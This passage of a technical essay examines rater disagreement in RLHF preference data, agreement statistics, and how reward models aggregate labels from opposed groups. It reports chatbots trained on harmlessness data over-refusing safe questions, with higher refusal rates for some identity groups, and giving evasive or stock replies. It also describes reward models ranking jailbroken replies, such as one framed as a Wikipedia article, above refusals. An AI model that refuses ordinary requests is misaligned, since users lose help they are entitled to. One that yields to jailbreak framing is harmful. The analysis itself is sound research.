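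The auditors labelled the replies themselves, usually with one person per reply. When they relabelled 400 replies, their chance-corrected agreement was a moderate 0.50, but they judged a similar number acceptable each time (54 in one round and 60 in the other), so the overall shares are more reliable than any single label. The "unhelpful" category is also broad, because it includes replies that ask for more information, which can be a sensible response to an unclear request.

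To see what a model would learn from such replies, the auditors trained three small, older language models on the dataset and tested them on 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones. When trained only on the helpfulness half, GPT-2 refused about 0.1% of each set. When trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe questions but also 34% of the safe ones. The auditors detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures include replies that only apologized for not understanding, as one model trained on the full dataset did when asked how to terminate a contract.

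The subjects that red-teamers chose also mattered. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming half, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness half. On a separate set of safe questions, the fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those about "older" people. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such identity terms cut GPT-2's refusals of the original safe questions from 34% to 23%. The same removal made little difference to one of the other two models, so the choice of subjects explains at most part of the overcaution.

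### The role or the chatbot?

Having red-teamers pick the worse reply does little to explain the audit's results, because a gatekeeper asked to pick the less harmful reply from the same pair should normally keep the one that the red-teamer rejects. If both replies help to frame an innocent man, neither rater can supply a good one.

The role had more influence on which pairs existed. Red-teamers wrote prompts to draw out bad replies, then continued the conversation from the worst ones. They also judged replies only on harm, so nonsense could beat a harmful answer despite being useless.

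The chatbot's weakness explains much of the rest, particularly the 44.5% of replies that were merely unhelpful. A capable model rarely answers with a string of punctuation or repeats the question. With a stronger chatbot, both replies might have been decent refusals, and the same raters following the same instructions would have produced a much better dataset.

Chehbouni and colleagues looked at two other datasets that help a little in separating these causes. In BeaverTails, raters ranked replies separately for harm and helpfulness, rather than picking the more harmful one to continue a conversation. Even so, 45% of the preferred replies were harmful by those raters' own labels, close to the share in Anthropic's data. The auditors also ran an automatic classifier over the harmless replies, and it marked 19% as unhelpful. In a benchmark of 58 harmlessness examples from Anthropic, the auditors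 judged 62% of the preferred replies acceptable and 12% harmful.

The BeaverTails result suggests that attack prompts and weak models can produce a large share of harmful "winners" without any reversed choice. The comparison is loose, because the datasets also differ in their chatbots, raters and definitions of harm. A better test would compare first turns with later ones in Anthropic's data. Nobody has yet steered the conversation at the first turn, so any later increase in harmful winners would roughly indicate how much the steering added.

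### Red-teamers as judges of their own attacks

After each conversation, red-teamers also rated how well their attack had worked, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 American workers, including those that supplied comparisons for Anthropic's reward models. The scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and attackers reported success about 35% of the time.

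Red-teamers have a reason to rate their own attacks as successful, since their job is to find failures. To check the ratings, the researchers had three other workers score the transcript of each of 1,000 of the attacks on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa among all four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's scores.

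Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the attacker. If kappa is treated as roughly an average over the pairs, an attacker and a reviewer agreed at about 0.43, compared with 0.55 for two reviewers. Reviewers thus disagreed a good deal among themselves, and somewhat more with attackers. These figures don't show which side gave higher scores, so they don't establish that attackers exaggerated. An attacker might equally have called an attempt a failure because the chatbot gave less than the attacker wanted, while a reviewer was shocked that it answered at all. The gap also can't be attributed entirely to the role, because attackers knew the aim of the attack and most came from a different work platform than the reviewers.

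### Taking the choice away from red-teamers

Anthropic next kept the red-teamers' prompts but dropped their choices. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke the chatbot and another 140,335 that a language model wrote in the same style. A chatbot first practiced criticizing and rewriting its own harmful replies. It then wrote two replies to each prompt, and another AI model judged which was better.

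For each pair, the AI judge received one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One was to choose the less harmful reply, the one "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two options became the label, so the label could reflect how close the choice was. The developers mixed these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both. People still shaped the helpfulness labels by choosing between replies, but they now shaped the harmlessness labels through prompts and principles.

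The researchers also changed the instructions for the people who tested the finished chatbots. If two replies were equally harmless, testers were to prefer the one that engaged with the question over the one that dodged it. The earlier instructions had no such rule, and Bai and colleagues believe that its absence, perhaps along with the reversed choice, had rewarded evasion.

Under the new instructions, testers rated the new chatbots as significantly more harmless than the ones trained on red-teamers' labels, and the researchers found the new ones almost never evasive. Part of that advantage comes from the test, because testers now marked down the evasion that the older chatbots' training data had rewarded. The older chatbots' lead in harmlessness over chatbots trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. The researchers attribute this mainly to the new instructions,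 although they had also changed the firm that supplied the testers.

When trained too much on the AI labels, the chatbot became harsh towards users or ended its replies with reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The reassurance resembles the earlier habit of recommending therapy, but it appeared even though no red-teamer had picked a reply. Stock phrases therefore seem to come partly from training too hard to raise any harmlessness score. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and by making the labels less extreme.

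The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show that people are still paid to attack models. But Anthropic's card doesn't make clear whether a red-teamer's choice between two replies still becomes a training label, or whether the attack now only supplies a prompt and another grader judges the replies.

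## Telling a clash of mandates from noise

Two raters may disagree about the MRI pair because one misread a response, or because one had no real opinion and would choose differently tomorrow. They may also have different values, and so disagree about how boldly a chatbot should argue on a patient's behalf. Or their mandates may conflict, because one is the patient advocate and the other is the insurer's reviewer.

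Each explanation calls for a different response. Training and spot checks reduce errors. A clearer question, or the option of answering "no preference", helps when raters are forming opinions on the spot. If raters have different values, the developer has to decide whether to follow the majority or serve different users differently. If their mandates conflict, someone with authority over both jobs has to decide which mandate takes priority. Treating a conflict of mandates as error can make things worse, because a developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the majority will mostly drop those in the smaller role.

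### Measures of agreement

Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, has the same formula as Fleiss' kappa, (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement), but calculates chance agreement differently. Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels, whereas Cohen's lets each rater have a different acceptance rate. If one rater accepts a share a of the items and the other a share b, Cohen's chance agreement is ab + (1 - a)(1 - b). Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, build on Cohen's version to compare two groups of raters because it allows for different rates.

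Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can weight a three-point gap on a scale more heavily than a one-point gap. The intraclass correlation (ICC) applies to numerical scores and estimates the share of their variation that comes from differences between the items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from error.

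Alpha and the ICC are read on the same scale as kappa. Journals often expect at least 0.6, but Wong and colleagues consider a fixed threshold unreasonable for subjective questions. Agreement on whether online comments are toxic, for example, usually falls between 0.2 and 0.4.

A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than chance would predict. This can happen when one rater tends to accept what the other rejects, but also when one rater is simply stricter. If one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2, chance agreement is calculated from their pooled scores and comes to about half. Their scores never match, so alpha is close to -1, even though neither rater has ranked any response above another. Cohen's kappa would be 0 for the same scores.

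### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The responses came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric together, then worked alone. They each scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of any potential harm, which produced 1,080 ratings in total.

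Agreement was poor on every factor. The ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for active listening, so differences between the responses accounted for only about 9% to 30% of the variation in scores. Four of the eight alphas were negative, but only the alpha for boundaries (-0.203) was clearly below zero. Psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the standard diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

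The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about most other topics. Their scores differed from their average by 0.598 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts and by 0.566 on those that might support self-harm, compared with 0.461 on responses about ADHD. The paper's abstract says that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but its table shows a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is modest, at 0.14 points, but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022).

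In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and generally passed those that would not. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot cannot know, so C gave a high mark for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. For A, a response met the standard for boundaries if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

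Jafari and colleagues conclude that further calibration would not resolve the disagreement, because someone would have to give up a defensible philosophy. The interviews support this best on boundaries, where A and C described standards that match their scores. Even there, the paper seems wrong to explain the negative alpha by saying that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, which could not happen if the psychiatrists had, on the whole, ranked the responses in opposite orders. A constant gap in strictness fits better, since A's average was 3.82 and C's was 2.13.

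The rubric may have widened that gap. It describes a 2 as having "no disclaimer" and overstepping into diagnosis, while a 4 must both state the AI's role clearly and recommend professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. Rewriting the rubric would settle such cases, but whoever rewrote it would be choosing between A's standard and C's.

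The harm scores fit the interviews less well. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the most potential for harm, because C gave the highest scores on both harm factors. But a 5 on the published rubric means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently saw the least.

The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States. Each rated every response once, so the study cannot show how consistent each rater was. No employer had imposed their outlooks, so it does not measure a conflict of mandates. It does show that experts with similar training and a shared rubric can still disagree widely, so disagreement between an advocate and a gatekeeper does not by itself show that their jobs caused it.

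### Opinions formed on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest instead that many labels express no settled view. They searched existing datasets for people who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, one person scored identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where the same person's scores for identical material differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Another four looked like failures to do the task properly, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. These shares don't apply to labels in general, because the researchers selected only cases where the scores clashed and inferred the causes from the content.

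The researchers also used a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Most people were more consistent. On pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

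The share of harm verdicts that flip without the inconsistent raters is probably lower than the paper's figure of 18.6%. According to the appendix, the verdict changed for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and for 11 prompts when only the less consistent half voted. The published figure appears to add these two separate tests together, since their total of 28 prompts is 18.7% of 150.

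Even 11.3% may exaggerate the effect of unstable opinions. The researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. But PluriHarms deliberately mixes harmless and harmful prompts, so a careful rater who separates innocent privacy questions from dangerous ones could look inconsistent, while someone who gave every privacy question an 80 would look perfectly consistent. Dropping a random half of the raters would presumably also have changed a few verdicts, because some were close.

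Showing people the same items again is a more direct test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Their slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. By contrast, when raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored the similarity of two responses a second time, no score moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. These raters had fairly stable views, but agreement between them (alpha) was only 0.329 to 0.606, depending on the kind of similarity.

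How consistent raters are with themselves also helps show how serious their disagreement with others is. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course label 720 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming data. They scored each reply separately and, at another time, chose between the two. The preferences implied by a person's scores agreed with their direct choices at a kappa of 0.50. Two different people agreed at about 0.40, so they disagreed with each other only a little more than with themselves. The change of format explains some of the self-disagreement, but a developer who saw only the 0.40 might think the raters had very different values.

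### Clues in the labels

A developer with no repeated items can still look for causes in the disputed responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several raters judged each pair of responses to ordinary requests. Leaving aside cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, raters favoured different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then labelled the likely causes in small samples of disputed pairs, often giving more than one cause per pair.

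| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. They have good evidence that the disagreements had reasonable causes, but weaker evidence about where the preferences came from. A disputed pair would look the same whether the rater who picked the shorter answer likes brevity, chose on a whim or was following an employer's style guide.

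A rater's labels across many items reveal more than a single dispute does. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) infer the unwritten safety policy that each rater seems to follow. Software first marks which of several hundred concepts, such as drugs or weapons, appear in each text. A simple model then finds which combinations of concepts best predict when a rater says "unsafe". Comparing the rules inferred for two raters shows what one objects to and the other does not.

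In a test of the method, one AI rater was told to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules reflected both instructions. For ordinary AI raters, the rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of labels on new texts, depending on the rater and dataset.

The researchers applied the method to people's labels in DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, and found several kinds of disagreement. Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better instructions should fix that misunderstanding. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing. The safety policy did not clearly cover such replies and needed clarifying. Raters' rules also differed by age and education, which the researchers treat as a difference in values.

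The same method could help find mandates. If nearly every gatekeeper's rules included "unsafe if it states a medical fact without evidence", and no advocate's did, their jobs would be a likely explanation. Guessing from people's backgrounds would work less well. In PluriHarms, raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm scores, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The traits did not include job role, so a developer who wants to know its effect has to record it.

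### A test with shared items

The most informative test is to have people in both roles label the same items:

1. Choose a few hundred items that both roles could plausibly judge, with enough variety that each role accepts about half.
2. Have at least four people in each role label every item independently, under their usual instructions.
3. Show each person some of the items again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of them, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session, with 15 to 20 repeats per person. By their estimate, 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project.
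4. Calculate kappa for each person against their own earlier labels, for pairs of people in the same role, and for pairs in different roles.
5. Shuffle the role labels among the raters and recalculate. If the real gap between same-role and cross-role agreement is larger than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of shuffling to test whether demographic groups label differently. The test needs enough raters. Six raters can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in ten. With four raters in each role there are 35 ways, which lowers that chance to one in 35.

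Suppose advocates and gatekeepers each accept half the items. Chance agreement is then 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If two people in the same role agree on 90% of items, their kappa is (0.9 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.8. If an advocate and a gatekeeper agree on 50%, their kappa is 0.

The labels follow the raters' roles, which suggests that their mandates cause the disagreement. If both roles applied the same standard and made only occasional careless mistakes, an advocate would agree with a gatekeeper about as often as with another advocate. If raters made up their opinions at random, colleagues in the same role would not agree as often as nine times in ten.

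A kappa of 0 means that knowing one role's verdict doesn't help you predict the other's. If gatekeepers rejected exactly what advocates accepted, agreement across roles would fall to about 10% and kappa to -0.8. Real gatekeepers and advocates would probably agree more than in either case, since neither would find much to object to in most chatbot answers.

A developer who had not recorded the roles would miss the pattern. With two labels from each role on every item, the two pairs of raters who share a role would agree 90% of the time, and the four pairs with different roles would agree 50% of the time. The average agreement would be 63%, which gives a kappa of 0.27. MultiPref has almost the same kappa, though all its raters had the same task.

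Comparing the three levels of agreement helps to narrow down the cause.

| Same person, repeated | Same role | Different roles | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Carelessness, or no settled opinion | Check attention and improve the question |
| High | Low | Low | Personal outlook, or different readings of the instructions | Clarify the instructions, then decide how to treat any remaining differences |
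| High | High | Low | The role, or something else its members share | Decide which mandate governs |

A few items with obvious answers can separate the two causes in the top row. Careless raters get some of these wrong, but attentive raters with no opinion on the harder items should get them right.

Whether agreement across roles counts as low depends on how well people agree within each role. Wong and colleagues divide the cross-group kappa by the square root of the product of the two within-group kappas. If both roles have a within-role kappa of 0.5 and the cross-role kappa is 0.4, the result is 0.8, which means that people in the two roles judge in much the same way and most of the disagreement would exist even if they all had the same role. In the main example, the result is 0.

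The test also works badly if nearly all labels are the same. If two people each accept 95% of items and agree on 90%, their kappa is about -0.05, because they would have agreed slightly more often by chance. The balance in the first step avoids this problem.

Roles may also differ only in how strict they are. Suppose gatekeepers accept 30% of items, and advocates accept all of those plus another 40%. The two roles agree on 60% of items and have a kappa of 0.31, even though they never disagree about which of two responses is better. Having both roles score responses on a scale would reveal this. The organisation would then only have to decide how strict to be, which may be easier than reconciling opposite ideas of a good answer.

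High agreement within a role doesn't prove that the mandate caused it. Gatekeepers may have similar temperaments or have learned from the same trainer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' preferences in the same direction. One test of the mandate's effect is to ask some raters to relabel items under the other role's instructions. If their labels change to match the other role's, the instructions are probably responsible. If not, the cause could be personal outlook, loyalty to an employer or fear of blame, and only an experiment that randomly assigns people to roles could separate these convincingly.

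A developer who knows each rater's role can remove careless labels without erasing the conflict. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) describes a statistical model that does this for groups with different backgrounds. On artificial data, it recovered the groups' true answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. Without a record of roles, a developer could still use an r-squared measure to estimate how much hidden context affects a reward model's scores, but could not tell from it whether that context is a rater's role, personal taste or inattention.

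## What one reward model does with labels from opposed groups

A developer with no record of who gave each label has little choice but to train one reward model on all the labels. The model gives each response a single score, even where advocates and gatekeepers would score it very differently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which responses get the highest scores.

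In their notation, u(a, z) is the value a rater sees in response a, where z is the hidden context (a term they introduced). Hidden context includes the rater's role, passing errors, and even the day of the week if that affects the choice. The rater picks the response with the higher value, or picks at random if the values are equal. Since the reward model never receives z, it can learn only what share of all labels favours one response over another.

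### Why scores follow average win rates

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, that every pair of responses is equally likely to come up, and that the same mix of raters judges every pair. It also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score, but a real reward model is a neural network, which has to score new responses by their resemblance to the ones in its training data.

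The main step is to ask what must be true once training has found the best-fitting scores. If the model predicted fewer wins for A than A really gets, raising A's score would improve the fit. If it predicted too many, lowering the score would. At the best fit, the two must therefore be equal:

average of σ(r(A) - r(c)) = average of P(A over c)

Both averages are over the responses c that A could be compared with, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a score gap into a probability. The left side increases with A's score. If comparing a response with itself counts as a draw, all responses are compared with the same set, so the one with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

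The equation is older than RLHF. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace it to the mathematician Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. They also prove a version for cases where some responses come up more often than others, in which more frequent opponents count for more in the average.

### How a 60% majority can lose

Suppose an assistant has three ways to answer the user whose scan was refused. It can write a full appeal (A), explain the insurer's criteria for approving scans (B), or refer the user to the insurer (C). From best to worst, advocates rank these A, B, C, and gatekeepers rank them B, C, A. Everyone labels honestly, and advocates supply 60% of the labels.

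| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Best-fitting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full appeal | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B: criteria | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C: referral | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, although raters prefer A to B in 60% of the labels. The fitted model predicts that raters will choose B over A about 58% of the time. Training only has to match each response's average win rate, and gatekeepers lower A's average because they prefer even a bare referral to an appeal. Reinforcement learning could then widen the gap, since with β at 0.1 the optimal policy would multiply the odds of B against A by about 21.

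A change in staffing can reverse the result. If advocates supply a share p of the labels, A's average win rate is p and B's is 1 - p/2, so A wins once p passes two thirds. In a team of 100 raters who label equally often, replacing one of the 34 gatekeepers with an advocate would switch the model's learned preference from B to A.

The result also depends on which responses raters see. Without C, A would win with any advocate majority. If C makes up a share c of the responses sampled for comparison, A wins only when advocates supply more than (1 + c)/2 of the labels, which is 55% when a tenth of the responses are referrals and 80% when three fifths are. Developers often sample these responses from their own model, so a model that often tells people to ring their insurer would help the gatekeepers, even though nobody ranks that answer first.

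*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) defines the property missing here, which is that adding a near-copy of an existing response should not significantly change the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models constantly produce near-copies by rewording an answer or changing its length. If the assistant had two wordings of C instead of one, with all four responses equally likely to come up, advocates would need 75% of the labels rather than 67%.

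Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. In the example, A would then beat both B and C, as it would with any majority of advocates. Halpern and colleagues identify this as a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. The vote would change the winner here even if the developer meant it only to clean up noisy labels.

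B may still be the better answer to train towards. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and B is the only response that neither group ranks last. Critics object that the rule rewards bland answers. A developer who wanted a compromise could reasonably choose B, but would have little reason to make that choice depend on how often the model produces C.

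### Strength of feeling

Comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer one response to another. Suppose advocates value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, because they think only an appeal will get the patient a scan. Gatekeepers value B at 3, C at 2 and A at 1. If 60% of the labels come from advocates, B gets the highest reward, even though its average value is 1.8 and A's is 6.4. If advocates instead supply 70% of the labels, and gatekeepers value A at -100 because they think it would be a legal disaster, A gets the highest reward even though its average value is -23.

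Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count in effect replaces the value a group puts on a response with the response's percentile in that group's ranking, then averages the percentiles. In their example, most users of a college-admissions assistant are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave out the information, even though poorer students may depend on it. The researchers don't claim that averaging values would always be better, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

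Pooled training ranks responses by average value if hidden context adds random noise to each response's value, the noise is drawn independently for every response from the same distribution, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Tiredness or careless reading might come close to meeting these conditions. Opposed mandates don't, because a gatekeeper objects whenever a response argues the patient's case, and that objection is correlated with a preference for B and C.

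A better training method can't fully solve the problem using comparisons alone. An example with two options and two equal groups is enough to prove this. Suppose option a is worth 0 to everyone. If option b is worth 3 to one group and -1 to the other, b is better on average. If b is worth 1 and -3 instead, a is better. The labels split evenly in both cases, so any method has to treat them alike and will get at least one wrong.

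In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how large the loss can be. They assume that each user values responses between 0 and 1 and chooses between them by a Bradley–Terry formula based on those values. A parameter, α, sets how consistently the user picks the more valuable response. When α is 5, a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. Even then, if each user supplies one comparison, every training method has a worst case in which users get at most about 39% of the average value they could have had.

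Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard RLHF that works directly from pairwise win rates, comes close to the best possible worst-case guarantee. Standard RLHF does worse in the worst case, especially when the trained model must stay close to its starting point. Without that limit, Nash learning would choose A in the insurance example, because A beats each of the other answers head to head. Gölz and colleagues looked for the most damaging mixtures of users, so their figures don't indicate how much value a typical system loses.

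### Helpful and harmless labels in one model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on Anthropic's dataset, in which helpfulness raters and red-teamers judged replies by opposite standards. They trained reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both. Each model then scored 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving help it should refuse. Each pair had one reply from ChatGPT and one from Claude, and only one of the two was safe.

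| Labels used in training | Jailbroken reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which a model gave the higher score to the reply that helpfulness raters chose. The model trained only on harmlessness labels did no better than chance on this measure. The pooled model kept most of the helpfulness accuracy, but it scored the jailbroken reply higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 7 for the harmlessness model. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign, and the pooled model scored the article above the refusal. These results are for reward models, and a chatbot trained on their scores might fall for jailbreaks at a different rate.

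Anthropic's two groups of raters seldom judged the same kind of prompt, which is a serious objection to treating this as a conflict between them. Their labels can clash only when the reward model applies what it learned from one kind of prompt to another.

When the researchers trained on the original labels, the pooled model matched its standard to the kind of prompt, as Bai and colleagues had suspected. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite objective, so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied. When asked to apply the same objective as the original rater, GPT-3.5 agreed with the rater only 63% of the time, so the relabelling probably added noise as well as conflict.

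Jailbreaks are a likely place for generalisation to fail, because they present harmful requests as ordinary ones. But Siththaranjan and colleagues don't report a jailbreak rate for the original labels, so we can't tell from the 25.1% how much the two groups clashed in practice. The figure is better evidence of what happens when people with opposed mandates judge the same prompts, as the patient advocate and the insurer's reviewer do.

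*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) suggests that noise was a large part of the problem with the original labels in Anthropic's data. Training a small open model on that data raised its agreement with the raters' choices from 57% to 74%, so it still preferred the rejected reply in 26% of pairs. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo judge the replies. When it had a preference, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those the reward model got wrong both times. Many of these repeated errors may therefore come from doubtful labels, though the two models could also share a bias that the raters didn't have.

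### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a range. One version gives each response an average score m and a standard deviation s, and predicts choices with this formula:

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) - m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. The other version spreads each response's probability over ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, a response that some raters like and others reject should get a wide range of scores, and more data would not narrow that range.

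The ranges provide a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

r-squared = variance of m / (variance of m + average of s²)

An r-squared of 1 means that the prompt and response explain all the variation in scores. The version with averages and standard deviations gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered r-squared in both versions, which suggests that the measure works. However, the two versions give quite different values for the same data, so a developer should compare datasets within one version and not treat any particular value as a sign of conflict.

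To reduce jailbreaks, the researchers scored each response by its 1% quantile, the score that only 1% of the probability falls below. This cut the ten-score version's jailbreak rate to 13.4%, or 25 of the 187 pairs, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The other version's rate fell to 20.3%. The improvement came from using the low quantile, because when the researchers scored responses by their averages, the two versions preferred the jailbroken reply in 32.1% and 30.5% of pairs, more often than the ordinary pooled model did.

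Scoring by a low quantile favours whichever group objects. In the jailbreak test, the objection that mattered came from the harmlessness labels. In the insurance example, the version with averages and standard deviations can fit the labels almost perfectly by giving A a very wide range and B and C narrow ones. Scoring by the 1% quantile then ranks the responses B, C, A, as the gatekeepers do.

| What the developer does | Share of labels advocates need for A to win |
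|---|---|
| Takes a majority vote on each pair first | More than 50% |
| Learns ranges and scores by the average | More than 50% |
| Fits one Bradley–Terry score to all the labels | More than 67% |
| Does the same after adding a second wording of C | More than 75% |
| Learns ranges and scores by the 1% quantile | More than 99% |

Gatekeepers would not always benefit. If they ranked a flat refusal first and advocates ranked it last, the refusal would get the wide range, and a low quantile would count against it. The method gives a small group something close to a veto, whether or not its objection is good. A developer might want that for instructions on making weapons but not for appeal letters.

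The experiment also doesn't measure all the drawbacks of caution. Helpfulness accuracy is calculated from mostly ordinary requests, so it wouldn't show whether the cautious score ranks refusals above answers when a harmless question sounds dangerous. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could instead train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness if someone had recorded which objective each label followed.

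### Keeping several reward functions

A range for each response can still leave out who disagrees. In the insurance example, it can show that raters are divided over A, but not that the people who dislike A also dislike other appeal letters. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, criticise distributional preference learning for this. They accept that the problem matters less for a chatbot's single reply than for a task with many steps, where one group might lose out at every step.

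The method keeps a set of reward functions and aims to include one that suits each group. It starts with many random candidates and puts the labels in random order. It drops every candidate that gets the first label wrong, then every remaining candidate that gets the next one wrong, and so on, skipping any label that all the remaining candidates get wrong. The survivor goes into the next generation, and the process repeats with new orders and small random changes to the candidates.

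If an advocate's label comes first, candidates that agree with advocates tend to survive, and likewise for gatekeepers. Over many rounds, the set should come to include both views without any record of the raters' roles. The researchers call the result Pareto-optimal, meaning roughly that each reward function satisfies some labels that the others don't.

On the jailbreak test, averaging the scores from the whole set gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and a helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%. Using the 10th percentile of the scores gave 15.0% and 65.7%. This jailbreak rate is much lower than the ordinary pooled model's 25.1%. It is slightly higher than the 13.4% from cautious distributional learning, but the difference is only about three prompts. The method's main advantage is that a developer can apply it to the last layer of a finished reward model in under an hour on one processor.

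Its theoretical guarantee assumes error-free labels, which matters for data as noisy as Anthropic's. A careless label is as likely to come first as a considered one, and could eliminate good candidates. A developer still has to decide which reward function to use for which person, or how to combine them. Combining them by taking a low percentile brings back the advantage for whoever objects.

### Label sets that already favour one side

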